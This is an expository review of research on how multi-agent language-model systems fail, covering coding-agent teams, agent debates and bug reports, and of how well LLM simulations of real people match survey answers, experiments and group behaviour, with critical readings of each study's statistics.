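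Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair some of the systems without changing the model. In ChatDev, clearer role instructions raised the share of programming tasks completed from 25 to 34 per cent. Having the agents repeat their work until a senior agent confirmed that they had addressed the reviewers' comments raised it to 41 per cent. These gains were useful and took little effort, but ChatDev still failed at most of the tasks.

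### Failures in debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates between agents on medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. In most tasks, three to seven agents debated for up to five rounds. All the agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters.

Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and Pitre and colleagues analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Language models did most of the labelling. On a sample of 200 runs, their labels closely matched human annotators' labels, scoring 0.91 for the broad groups and 0.84 for the detailed types on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

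| Group | Failed runs affected | Share of all labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery: the group fails to repair an error or keep a better answer | 95 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Consensus: the group agrees too early or settles on a wrong majority | 83 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Coordination: the roles, moderator or procedure cause trouble | 53 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Tools and evidence | 45 per cent | 11 per cent |
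| Reasoning | 43 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Communication | 14 per cent | 3 per cent |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main problem is often the agents' failure to correct a mistake, not the mistake itself. But their definition of a recovery failure fits almost any debate that runs for several rounds and ends with a wrong answer. Their selection of runs also favors this conclusion. They left out the 332 failures that ended after one round, which are the clearest cases of an isolated first mistake. Those debates typically ended early because all the agents agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

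The failures are more informative when compared with 500 successful debates. About 91 per cent of the successes also contained an error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35 per cent. Premature consensus, where agents agree without checking the answer, appeared in 20 per cent of successes and 71 per cent of failures. However, the two sets were labelled differently. The model that labelled the failures was told that they had failed, which could make it more likely to call an agreement premature, while the model that labelled the successes was not told the outcome.

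### Why a label is not a cause

Another part of the same study supports this doubt. To train an early-warning system, Pitre and colleagues matched 152 wrong debates with 152 right ones on the same questions, and a model labelled all 304 without being shown the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between right and wrong debates. Labelling noise may have hidden some of the difference, since two labelling runs agreed with a kappa of only 0.62, but noise alone would be unlikely to hide a gap as large as the one between 20 and 71 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from hindsight and harder questions.

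A sample of failures also lacks a denominator. Suppose premature consensus really does occur in 71 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of successes. For a system that fails half the time, the chance that a debate with this label ends in failure is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.71}{0.5 \times 0.71 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = 0.78$$

For a system that fails 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.28, so a developer who stopped every such debate would mostly interrupt successful ones. The developer can't use the share of failures with a given label to tell which of these systems they have.

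Looking only at failures also makes discussion seem more harmful than it was. Across all debates on the six sets of non-coding questions, discussion corrected a wrong initial majority 21 per cent of the time and overturned a right one 4 per cent of the time. Some of the gain may come from agents that had at first declined to answer. Discussion spoiled more answers than it corrected only on ethics questions. Choi and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared debate with a simple vote, but many of the agents in these debates could also look up evidence.

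To find the causes of failures, researchers have to change something and run the system again. Pitre and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in one respect on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent on questions that required linking several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference, and neither did assigning roles or adding a supervisor. Providing the relevant documents was the most effective remedy tested, although someone who read only the failure labels might have concluded that the agents needed a better way to settle disagreements.

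Group size affected how debates failed. The majority overrode a correct minority in 11 per cent of debates with three agents and 18 per cent of debates with seven.

### How the two accounts compare

Both studies found that errors often survive because nobody checks them properly. System design problems are the largest group of failures in MAST, but the nearest equivalent in the debates, coordination, accounts for only 12 per cent of labels. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. ChatDev's agents have to turn a loosely worded request into a program, so they have many chances to misread it, whereas the debating agents received a precise question and a fixed procedure.

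The categories also differ. MAST has no separate group for recovery, so a debate in which agents ignore a correction could fall under misalignment or verification. The percentages therefore apply to particular tasks, systems and definitions, and the mix may be different in a new system.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, are more confident that such categories reflect something general. They grouped the failures reported in 27 papers into six clusters and find it somewhat reassuring that MAST's three groups map closely onto two of these clusters. But they started with categories that included MAST's 14 failure types, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation. Only two of the 27 papers focused mainly on coordination between agents.

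MAST has nevertheless proved practical as a checklist. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (December 2025) worked with IBM Research to apply it to agents that handle faults in computer systems, where the standard benchmark gives little more than a success rate.

### What developers report

Bug reports show a different set of problems. Shah and colleagues collected 13,602 resolved bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source projects, including AutoGen, and analysed a sample of 385. They found 34 types of fault. The most common root cause was a data mismatch, where one part of the program produces data in a form that another cannot accept (28 per cent). The second was a change in outside software that the project depended on (22 per cent).

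These are ordinary software faults, and they can stop a run before any misunderstanding between agents can occur. A study that blames the agents for every failed run would miss them. But bug reports have the opposite bias. If a planner misreads a sales file, the library has worked as intended and its developers have nothing to repair, so the mistake is unlikely to appear in a sample of resolved faults.

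Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 practitioners, who gave the fault types an average relevance rating of 3.97 out of 5. Of the respondents, 83.8 per cent said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. The gaps they mentioned included coordination between agents and failures of meaning. The ratings show that developers recognised the listed faults, but they don't measure how often developers encountered them. The gaps are more revealing because respondents raised them without prompting.

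### Turning failures into a test

Some coordination failures happen because an agent doesn't keep track of what another agent knows. Ishfaq and Melo tried to build a test of this ability from the misalignment failures in the MAST dataset. They kept a trace only if it met four conditions: another agent had an identifiable role, belief or intention; the acting agent failed to account for it; the trace showed what a better action would have been; and the case could be turned into a clear question and answer. In a scheduling example, the question is which time format the coder treats as valid and what the tester should do about it.

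Only 39 of the 242 traces they examined met all four conditions. They had already set aside another 258 traces from AG2, in which an assistant worked with a partner that only ran code and so had no beliefs to keep track of. The dataset still labels these traces as misalignment between agents, so the label evidently covers many problems that have little to do with understanding another agent.

Two people independently sorted 18 of the traces and agreed on 17, for a kappa of 0.92. Eight of the 18 were AG2 traces, which were easy to rule out. Without them, kappa would be about 0.84, based on only ten traces.

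Ishfaq and Melo also used the 39 questions to train a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 28 new questions, the trained and untrained versions passed the same two. The training had barely changed the model's internal values, so the result does not show whether training on such questions helps. The scoring was also crude. It measured how many words an answer shared with the expected one, so a model could understand the other agent and still fail because it phrased its answer differently.

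### Bad organisation or weak models?

Better models alone may not be enough to prevent these failures. Ishfaq and Melo read the MAST results as showing that most failures come from specification and coordination, not from weaknesses in the underlying models. Albayaydh and colleagues add that researchers were studying coordination problems in groups of software agents decades before language models existed.

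The repairs to ChatDev are the best evidence for this view, because they improved performance without changing the model. But they show only that better organisation helped that model. A stronger model might have followed the original instructions correctly and gained little from the repairs.

Other failures look more like weaknesses of the model. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model first lists the agents to recruit, in a set format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, formatting errors caused 53 per cent of its failures on a test of general knowledge and 57 per cent on mathematics problems. Stronger models make fewer of these errors. A developer could also avoid them with the same small model by writing the list of agents into the code.

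The type of failure also varies between models in the same framework. Ishfaq and Melo examined MetaGPT traces and found that 28 of the 53 with GPT-4o met their conditions, compared with four of the 47 with Claude and none of the 86 with CodeLlama. This suggests that MetaGPT's organisation alone does not determine how its agents fail. However, the traces may not have covered the same tasks, and the figures describe the kinds of failure, not how often each model failed.

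Stronger models have not eliminated coordination failures. In the forecasting experiment by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, agents criticising one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another, later agents in a pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident forecast without checking it. These individual cases cannot show whether such failures have become rarer.

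Many failures have more than one possible remedy, so organisation and ability are not entirely competing explanations. A better planner might have avoided the wrong total by looking at the sales file before making its plan. With the original planner, a line of code that checked for repeated order numbers would have caught the mistake. The line of code is cheaper and more dependable for a known problem, but a better model is more likely to help with problems nobody anticipated.

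Researchers could measure the two effects by running the same tasks with an older and a newer model, each under the original and the repaired organisation. If the repair helps the newer model much less, the original failures were largely due to weak models. If it helps both equally, better models alone will not solve the problem. Formatting errors will probably fade first. Failures caused by missing information should last longer, because even a better model can't use a fact that another agent hasn't shared, although it may be better at asking for it.

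## Tests of simulated people against real people

To find out whether simulated voters answer as real ones would, researchers have to give real people the same questions or decisions and compare the results.

The comparison depends on whether the simulation is meant to match an individual (how this voter will answer), a distribution (how many voters will say yes), a treatment effect (how much a leaflet changes the answer) or a group dynamic (what happens once the voters talk to each other).

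A simulation that predicts individual answers well may not predict the overall distribution of answers, or the effect of an intervention. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a new bypass. A simulation that predicts "yes" for everyone gets 60 individuals right but overstates support by 40 percentage points. One that assigns exactly 60 yes answers to voters at random matches the distribution perfectly, but on average gets only 52 individuals right (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4). Neither result shows that the simulation can predict the effect of a leaflet about traffic noise.

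### An agent for each of 1,052 people

Smallville's characters were invented, but in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) based their agents on 1,052 real American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script covered topics from childhood to views on policing, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To question an agent, the program put the person's whole transcript into the prompt and instructed GPT-4o to answer as that person.

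The participants and their agents then took the same tests. These included a personality questionnaire and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Both also played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview.

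People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues measured each agent against its participant's own consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the agent matches}}{\text{share that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

Suppose Ann answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her agent matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. In the actual study, agents matched an average of 68.85 per cent of participants' answers, participants repeated an average of 81.25 per cent of their own, and the average normalised accuracy was 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

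### How to read the 85 per cent

Ann's agent gets 68 of her 100 answers right, so the 85 per cent score is not the share of answers that the agents got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, makes the same point and adds that the score covers questionnaires and tasks, not conversation. Nobody has shown that a close relative would mistake an agent for the person it simulates.

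Random guesses would match about 35 per cent of the survey answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.44, not zero. An agent can also score above 1. Suppose Ben's answer to a question depends on his mood, and he says yes 80 per cent of the time. He gives the same answer on two occasions 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always says yes matches him 80 per cent of the time and scores 1.18 (0.80/0.68). An agent can therefore score 1 without capturing everything predictable about a person.

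Some questions hardly test whether an agent can predict how a particular person would answer. The agents were right 94 per cent of the time about whether participants would approve of a police officer hitting someone for using obscene language, but the agents' answers had essentially no correlation with the participants' answers. Presumably almost everyone disapproved, so an agent could do well by answering as most people would.

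### What the later version found

The team's revised version, published in 2026 as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that had appeared in the interview in nearly the same words. They also built agents from the participants' other survey answers, with and without the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the economic games, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
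| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographics | 60 per cent | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69 per cent | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 73 per cent | 0.29 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | About 80 per cent | 0.21 |

Detailed personal information clearly improved the predictions of survey answers, but it did not help with the games. There, even the best-informed agents did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

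The 2024 version had reported a correlation of 0.66 for the games, but that figure compared each participant's five choices with the agent's five choices. An agent could score well by reproducing the common pattern of being more generous in one game than in another. The revised analysis compared different people within the same game and found an average correlation of only 0.09 for the GPT-4o agents, so the agents' choices barely distinguished generous participants from selfish ones.

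A long interview may not be necessary. When the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, the agents still matched 67.1 per cent of survey answers, compared with 69.4 per cent for the full transcript. By this estimate, about 24 minutes of interview gives three-quarters of the improvement over using demographics. Turning the transcript into bullet points also made little difference, so the agents relied mostly on the content of people's answers rather than their wording.

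Better models also improved accuracy modestly. In a sample of 50 participants, accuracy was 70 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol, 5 percentage points higher than with GPT-4o. When asked the same questions again, the participants themselves gave the same answers 80 per cent of the time.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and others have related financial interests. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, and the revised paper corrects several earlier figures. Even so, a replication by another group with different participants would be valuable. A data set by Toubia and colleagues, which contains answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, could supply the data.

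### Too little variety and too much consistency

An agent modelled on a specific person is often called a digital twin. Peng and colleagues compared such twins to "funhouse mirrors" because the twins distorted the people they represented in systematic ways. Park and colleagues repeated several of their tests and added others.

| Measure | Agents given demographics | Agents given interviews and survey answers | Participants |
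| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of survey questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The first row shows that the agents' answers were too similar. The other two show that each agent's opinions were too consistent with one another. A simulated conservative is more likely than a real one to hold the expected view on every issue, and so less likely to support stricter gun laws or distrust big companies. A researcher who used these agents to study polarisation would find a society far more divided along party lines than the real one.

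Agents that knew only a person's demographics also gave generic answers. They agreed with an agent that knew nothing about the person 75 per cent of the time, but with the person only 61 per cent. Agents that had interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73 per cent) than with the agent that knew nothing about them (64 per cent).

Stereotyping follows a similar pattern. When agents worked from a paragraph that participants had written about themselves, their answers were 15.6 percentage points closer to a prediction from demographics than to the participants' actual answers. With interviews and survey answers, they were 3.6 points closer to the actual answers than to the demographic prediction.

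Agents also matched some groups' answers less accurately than others'. In the original GPT-4o study, agents given demographics matched 63 per cent of extremely liberal participants' answers but 49 per cent of conservatives'. Interviews raised these figures to 71 and 63 per cent. With Claude Opus 5.5, interviews and survey answers together reduced the largest gap between ideological groups from 7.9 to 5.2 points. Participants' own consistency varied by the same amount between these groups, so the remaining gap may mostly reflect how settled people's opinions are.

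A model that predicts individuals better can reproduce the spread of their answers less well. With interviews, Claude Opus 5.5 was about 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the sample of 50 participants, but its agents' answers had 84 per cent of the participants' spread, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4o. This can happen for the reason shown in the bypass example, where the best guess about any one voter is "yes", so a simulation that always makes the best guess has no opponents of the bypass.

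Agents can also be too sensible to represent real people. In the economic games, their average choices were closer than real people's to the choice that would earn the most money, and richer personal data did not reduce this tendency. A related problem is hyper-accuracy, in which simulated people correctly answer factual questions that a real crowd would get wrong. An agent playing a 70-year-old retired bus driver may give the correct melting point of aluminium because the underlying model can supply it. This matters for studies of rumours or misinformation because agents that already have the facts are hard to mislead.

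Training a model on the participants' interviews and survey answers reduced some of these problems. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in this way, and it closed 69 per cent of the gap between demographic agents and real people on their eight measures of distortion. The larger Claude model, which was given the same information in its prompt but not trained on it, closed 53.5 per cent. In the games, however, the trained model gave the same answer for almost every participant.

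### Matching a population without its members

A simulation can get a distribution of answers roughly right without data on specific individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a model that used no interviews or individual records. It measures error with the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. If 60 per cent of real people say yes and 54 per cent of simulated people do, the distance is 0.06.

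On opinion surveys, the model's distance was 0.061, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's. The model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for Claude and 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude did better on new questions, with a distance of 0.033 against 0.047.

A very simple method, using the national figure, also produces small distances. On questions held back from training, its distance was 0.056, compared with 0.045 for the model. The simulation therefore removed about a fifth of an error that was already small. That could be useful to somebody who needs to know how young people in one country differ from old people, but would add little for somebody who only needs the national result.

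We also can't tell from the results whether any simulated individual resembles a real one. Even a perfect match on national opinion would be little help to a pollster using the model to decide which households to visit.

### Experimental effects in the right direction and the wrong size

Researchers often want to predict the effect of a change, such as rewording a health warning. Park and colleagues' five experiments tested whether agents could predict such effects. In four of them, the participants showed a clear effect, and the interview-based agents showed one in the same direction. The fifth measured willingness to harm people whom participants had been led to see as less than human, and neither the participants nor these agents showed a significant effect.

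The agents did much worse at predicting individual responses in the same experiments. GPT-4o agents given interviews matched 24 per cent of participants' responses, while participants matched 48 per cent of their own responses when they repeated the experiments two weeks later. A simulation can therefore get the average effect of a treatment broadly right while getting most individual responses wrong.

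The effects were also too large among the agents. Claude agents based on interviews and survey answers typically showed effects 4.9 times as large as the participants did, and agents based on demographics showed effects 8.2 times as large. This is partly because the agents' answers varied too little. Researchers usually measure an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, so even a small difference looks large when everyone in a group gives a similar answer.

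This could ruin a real experiment planned with a simulation. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to one over the square of its size. If the simulated effect is 4.9 times too large, the researcher will recruit only

$$\frac{1}{4.9^2} \approx \frac{1}{24}$$

of the people required. An experiment that needs 960 participants would have 40, and would probably find nothing.

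The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effects in agents and in participants, which the revised paper corrects to 0.68. The original analysis had divided by the wrong quantity in one experiment, which made that effect about 23 times too large for both agents and participants. This one extreme value in both sets was enough to produce a near-perfect correlation. The corrected figure is very uncertain because there were only five experiments, and its confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 0.98. The Claude agents with interviews and survey answers reached 0.92, which is encouraging but also based on five experiments.

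The agents were even less reliable at predicting who responds to a treatment. The GPT-4o agents with interviews showed differences between subgroups in nine of 30 comparisons, but in seven of those nine the human participants showed none. A company that used such a simulation to choose which customers to send an advertisement would mostly be acting on differences that don't exist.

### Predicting what somebody will write

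Multiple-choice answers are a narrow test, because agents in most social simulations have to talk to each other. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict real people's comments in English, German and Luxembourgish. For each of 650 users per language, a model received up to 29 earlier exchanges and a new post or article, and had to write the user's reply. The three models, at about 8 billion parameters each, were far smaller than the leading ones.

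The researchers compared the predicted and actual comments by counting shared words and phrases and by comparing meanings, much as Smallville's memory search does. The comparison of meanings gives a distance, where zero is a perfect match. The researchers also trained the models on comments from 3,800 other users in each language.

| Llama 3.1 | Overlap in phrases, before and after training | Distance in meaning, before and after training |
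| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.053 → 0.083 | 0.420 → 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 → 0.095 | 0.509 → 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

In English, training improved both form and meaning. In German, it made the comments look more like real ones but brought them hardly any closer in meaning. In Luxembourgish, all three models' comments moved further from real ones in meaning, even though their length became much closer. Someone judging the Luxembourgish comments by how authentic they looked would therefore have preferred the version that was worse at capturing what people meant.

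Individual predictions varied greatly. When someone complained about a pointless meeting, one user replied that it was the story of their life. The untrained model replied that the meeting sounded annoying, while the trained model told the person to be grateful for having a job. In a simulated discussion, the trained model's reply might have started an argument that didn't happen in the real one.

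The measure of meaning is fairly crude. After a post about a bereavement, the untrained model offered condolences, as the real user had, and the distance was 0.29. Elsewhere, the distance was smaller, at 0.27, even though the model insulted somebody where the real user had only expressed dislike of a brand of sweets. A small improvement in the average may therefore not reflect a difference readers would notice.

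The study also compared a user's past comments with a biography that another model had inferred from them. The comments consistently worked better, and after training the biography added nothing useful. This fits the findings from the interviews. Evidence about a particular person helps more than a description, probably because the model fills the gaps in a description with a stereotype.

### Understanding what another agent knows

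Conversation also requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested this ability in Concordia with 200 short simulations. In one scenario, a character asks another, "Can you open the window?" The window's handle is broken, and the researchers varied which character knew this.

If only the listener knows that the handle is broken, the question is a polite request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect the listener to take the question literally, as asking whether the window can be opened despite the broken handle. The program gave each character only its own memories, so the listener had no direct access to what the speaker knew. The model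 chose the listener's next action from four options.

The model often chose actions that did not fit what the characters believed. It also struggled to work out how an action would affect the other character, a task the game master handles in Concordia. A realistic setting and separate memories were evidently not enough to make the agents reason about each other.

These results apply mainly to GPT-4o-mini, the small 2024 model used in the experiments, although the paper's abstract refers to GPT-4. A newer model might do much better. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. When both people know the handle is broken, a real listener might take the question as a joke or a hint to call a repairman. Giving the same scenes to human participants would show how often people choose the expected action.

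### Simulated children who behave as described

In *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, Fu (2026) used Concordia to simulate two types of aggression in children. Reactive aggression is an angry response to a perceived threat, while proactive aggression is a calculated way to get something. Experiments on aggression are difficult to run with real children because a researcher would have to provoke them.

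Fu simulated four eight-year-old boys: one reactively aggressive, one proactively aggressive, one both, and one not aggressive. Each faced eight situations, such as a classmate pushing him during an argument, and had a four-turn exchange with a simulated classmate. Fu repeated each situation 60 times per boy, for 1,920 runs in total. The aggressive boys differed strongly from the non-aggressive one, and the differences were stable across runs.

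The instructions made much of this likely. They describe the reactive boy as almost always thinking first that the other child did it on purpose, and they explain at length that the proactive boy recognises accidents and shrugs them off. Several situations then test whether a boy treats an ambiguous event as deliberate. The results show that the model can follow a detailed description consistently, which a simulation needs, but they can't show that the description is true of real children.

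Fu compared the agents with people less directly, by checking their stories against earlier research and against interviews in which researchers had asked real participants about the same eight situations. Fu concludes that the agents "accurately reproduce" the types of aggression. That claim goes too far, because all 1,920 runs simulated the same four invented boys. A stronger test would build agents from the records of particular children, without telling the model which type each child was, and compare the predictions with what those children did next.

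### Attitude-change experiments in Concordia

In a 1959 experiment, people spent a long time turning pegs on a board and were then paid to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Leon Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In his account, $20 was enough to justify the lie, but people paid only $1 had to persuade themselves that they meant it.

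Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, recreated this and two other classic experiments in Concordia. They built three agents, each based on a competing theory written as a series of questions for the model to answer before acting. The first agent followed Festinger. The second followed Elliot Aronson, who thought that only conflicts with a person's self-image matter, and the third followed Daryl Bem, who thought that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A fourth agent had no theory. All four ran on Gemma 2, with 50 simulations per condition.

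| Result | Original participants | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | No theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment after a small payment (−5 to 5) | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment after a large payment (−5 to 5) | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Chose to eat a worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Chose to eat a worm when free to choose from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

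The agents with theories reproduced the main patterns, but the agent without one did not. The effect sizes were less accurate. Between 8 and 22 per cent of the agents with theories ate a worm, while none of the free participants in the original study did. Matyas and colleagues claim only to have reproduced the patterns.

The researchers had to make many adjustments to get even these results. At first, agents treated the peg-turning as meditation or a challenge to their concentration, so the researchers added a memory that it was "tedious and somewhat boring". Agents also wanted to help the stressed experimenter whatever the payment, so the researchers emphasised several times in the prompts how small or generous it was. In an experiment on rating consumer products, agents distrusted the manufacturers and raised concerns about surveillance until the researchers gave them a memory of having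 no ethical concerns and finding the experimenter trustworthy.

The worm caused other problems. Some agents objected on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics, and one complained that a review board had not given approval. Others saw worms as a good source of protein. The problems came partly from the opening scene, where every agent waited in a library. This seemed to make them act like academics, and the researchers fixed it by letting each agent start somewhere that suited its character.

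Matyas and colleagues regard these adjustments as findings. The original theories don't mention that participants must trust the experimenter or find repetitive work dull, perhaps because researchers in the 1950s took both for granted. Anyone building a simulation has to write such conditions down, and psychologists could then test them on people.

The match is weak evidence about simulated people, though. The team kept changing the agents and their surroundings until the known results appeared, so the agreement is partly a result of when they chose to stop. The Festinger agent's prompt even included the statement that people usually justify what they have done instead of reversing it, which nearly gives away the expected result. All three theories passed, so the simulations can't show which is right. A harder test would be to fix the prompts and then run an experiment whose result the team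 did not know.

The adjustments also seem to show that an agent's willingness to cooperate depends on which associations the scene brings up. Isabella in Smallville accepted almost every suggestion, and the Concordia agents were eager to help a stressed stranger, but some Concordia agents quarrelled with an experimenter whom most people in the 1950s would have obeyed. Researchers therefore can't correct for excessive agreeableness by reducing it by the same amount in every agent.

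### From accurate individuals to accurate groups

None of these experiments compared a simulated group with a real one. The closest example in earlier sections is by He and colleagues, who simulated the spread of news about the Higgs boson and checked it against real interactions. Such comparisons are rare, and good results for individuals can't replace them, because a small error in simulating individuals can grow when they respond to each other.

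Suppose five neighbours decide independently whether to build a shared fence, and all five must agree. If each real neighbour agrees 80 per cent of the time, the fence goes ahead 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If each simulated neighbour agrees 95 per cent of the time, it goes ahead 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). An error of 15 percentage points for each individual becomes an error of 44 points for the group.

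The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a more extreme case, in which 100 people are in a square and each will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, each person who joins prompts the next, and eventually all 100 riot. If a simulation gets one person slightly wrong, so that the one who needed a single other rioter needs two, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in.

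The simulation described 99 of the 100 people perfectly, and a survey of the simulated people's attitudes would give nearly the same results as a survey of the real people. Yet it predicted one rioter when there were 100. The lack of variety in agents' answers is especially worrying here because it can remove the people who start such a chain.

A real riot also happens only once, so a single mismatch would not prove the simulation wrong. Researchers would do better to start with groups they can observe many times, such as mock juries or buyers in a laboratory market. They could then build an agent for each member, run the simulated groups as often as the real ones, and compare how often each outcome occurs.

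## Reviews and audits of simulation studies

Researchers check simulated societies in several ways, only some of which use data about real people. To find out which methods they use, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies, including Smallville and Project Sid, in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. They selected the studies by searching a database of research papers in March 2025, screening the 209 results and following up references. Each study had several interacting agents and aimed to reproduce human behaviour.

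### How researchers checked 35 simulations

Larooij and Törnberg judge the studies by operational validity, which is whether a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. If researchers build a simulated social network to find out how a new feed would change what people share, they need to know whether simulated users share the same things as real users after seeing the same posts. Simulated posts that read like real ones are little help in establishing this.

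Fourteen of the studies relied mainly on resemblance to a well-known social pattern, such as the formation of echo chambers. Twelve relied mainly on the judgement of experts, crowdworkers or a language model, and 12 relied mainly on comparison with data about people. Some studies had more than one main method. Fifteen studies used only subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main evidence.

A simulation can seem believable and still be wrong. People are bad at telling a model's text from a person's, but researchers who measure the text find that agents write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do. Language models are questionable judges too, because they tend to favour their own output. Reproducing a well-known pattern is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because the papers that describe the pattern are probably in the model's training data. A simulation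 may also reproduce a pattern at the wrong strength. In one simulation of Reddit, agents followed the first vote on a comment, as people do, but more strongly. A researcher who checked only whether a herd effect appeared would have counted this as a success.

One person classified all 35 studies, so the exact counts are uncertain. The line between subjective and objective is also debatable. Larooij and Törnberg generally count a comparison with a known pattern as subjective, although one such study measured whether the connections in its network followed a mathematical distribution common on social media. Their other main criticism, that most of the studies reported a single run, does not depend on these labels.

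Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a model. At 100 input and 100 output tokens per call, a run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs. These would cost $5,000 or $100,000, although the review gives the second figure as $500,000. Real prompts are usually much longer than 100 tokens because they include an agent's memories. Even so, ten runs with the same settings would have cost about $50 at the lower price, so many teams could have afforded more than one run.

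Researchers have traditionally defended a simulation as either simple enough to understand or tested against data. In Schelling's checkerboard model, anyone can see why the counters separate, while planners can check a detailed traffic model against counts of real cars. Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations with language models are currently too complex to explain and too poorly checked to trust. In their preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they saw reasons to believe that language models will make validation harder. The published version says only that they may do so, and suggests using these simulations to develop early ideas.

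### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, they identify five problems and argue that researchers can make progress on all of them.

| Problem | Example | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little diversity | Models nearly always make the same choice in a game where people's choices vary | Give agents long interviews with real people |
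| Bias, or systematic errors about particular groups | Most simulated American pharmacists are men, although 60 per cent of real ones are women | Supply more background than a demographic label |
| Sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please | An agent trusts another player because the instructions tell it to | Prompt the model to predict as an expert, not to play the person |
| Alienness, or human-like answers produced in a non-human way | Personality traits correlate much more strongly than they do in people | Simulate underlying traits and study the model's internal workings |
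| Poor generalisation | A model does well on a famous survey but badly on a new population | Test it on data that did not exist when its training ended |

The game in the first row shows how much variety a simulation can lose. Each of two players picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the other player. A player who expects the other to pick 20 should pick 19, one who expects 19 should pick 18, and so on. People stop at different points in this reasoning, and their median choice is 17. Models almost always picked 19 or 20.

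Bias is hard to fix because removing a stereotype can make a simulation less accurate. About 90 per cent of executives at the largest American companies are men. A model trained to avoid stereotypes may generate equal numbers of male and female executives, which would distort a study of how real executives behave.

The strongest evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the actual effects. Anthis and colleagues describe this as 91 per cent of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 83 per cent. Ordinary people who guessed the results reached a correlation of 0.84, so much of what GPT-4 predicted was fairly obvious. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the results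 that people found hard to guess, which is where a simulation would be most useful.

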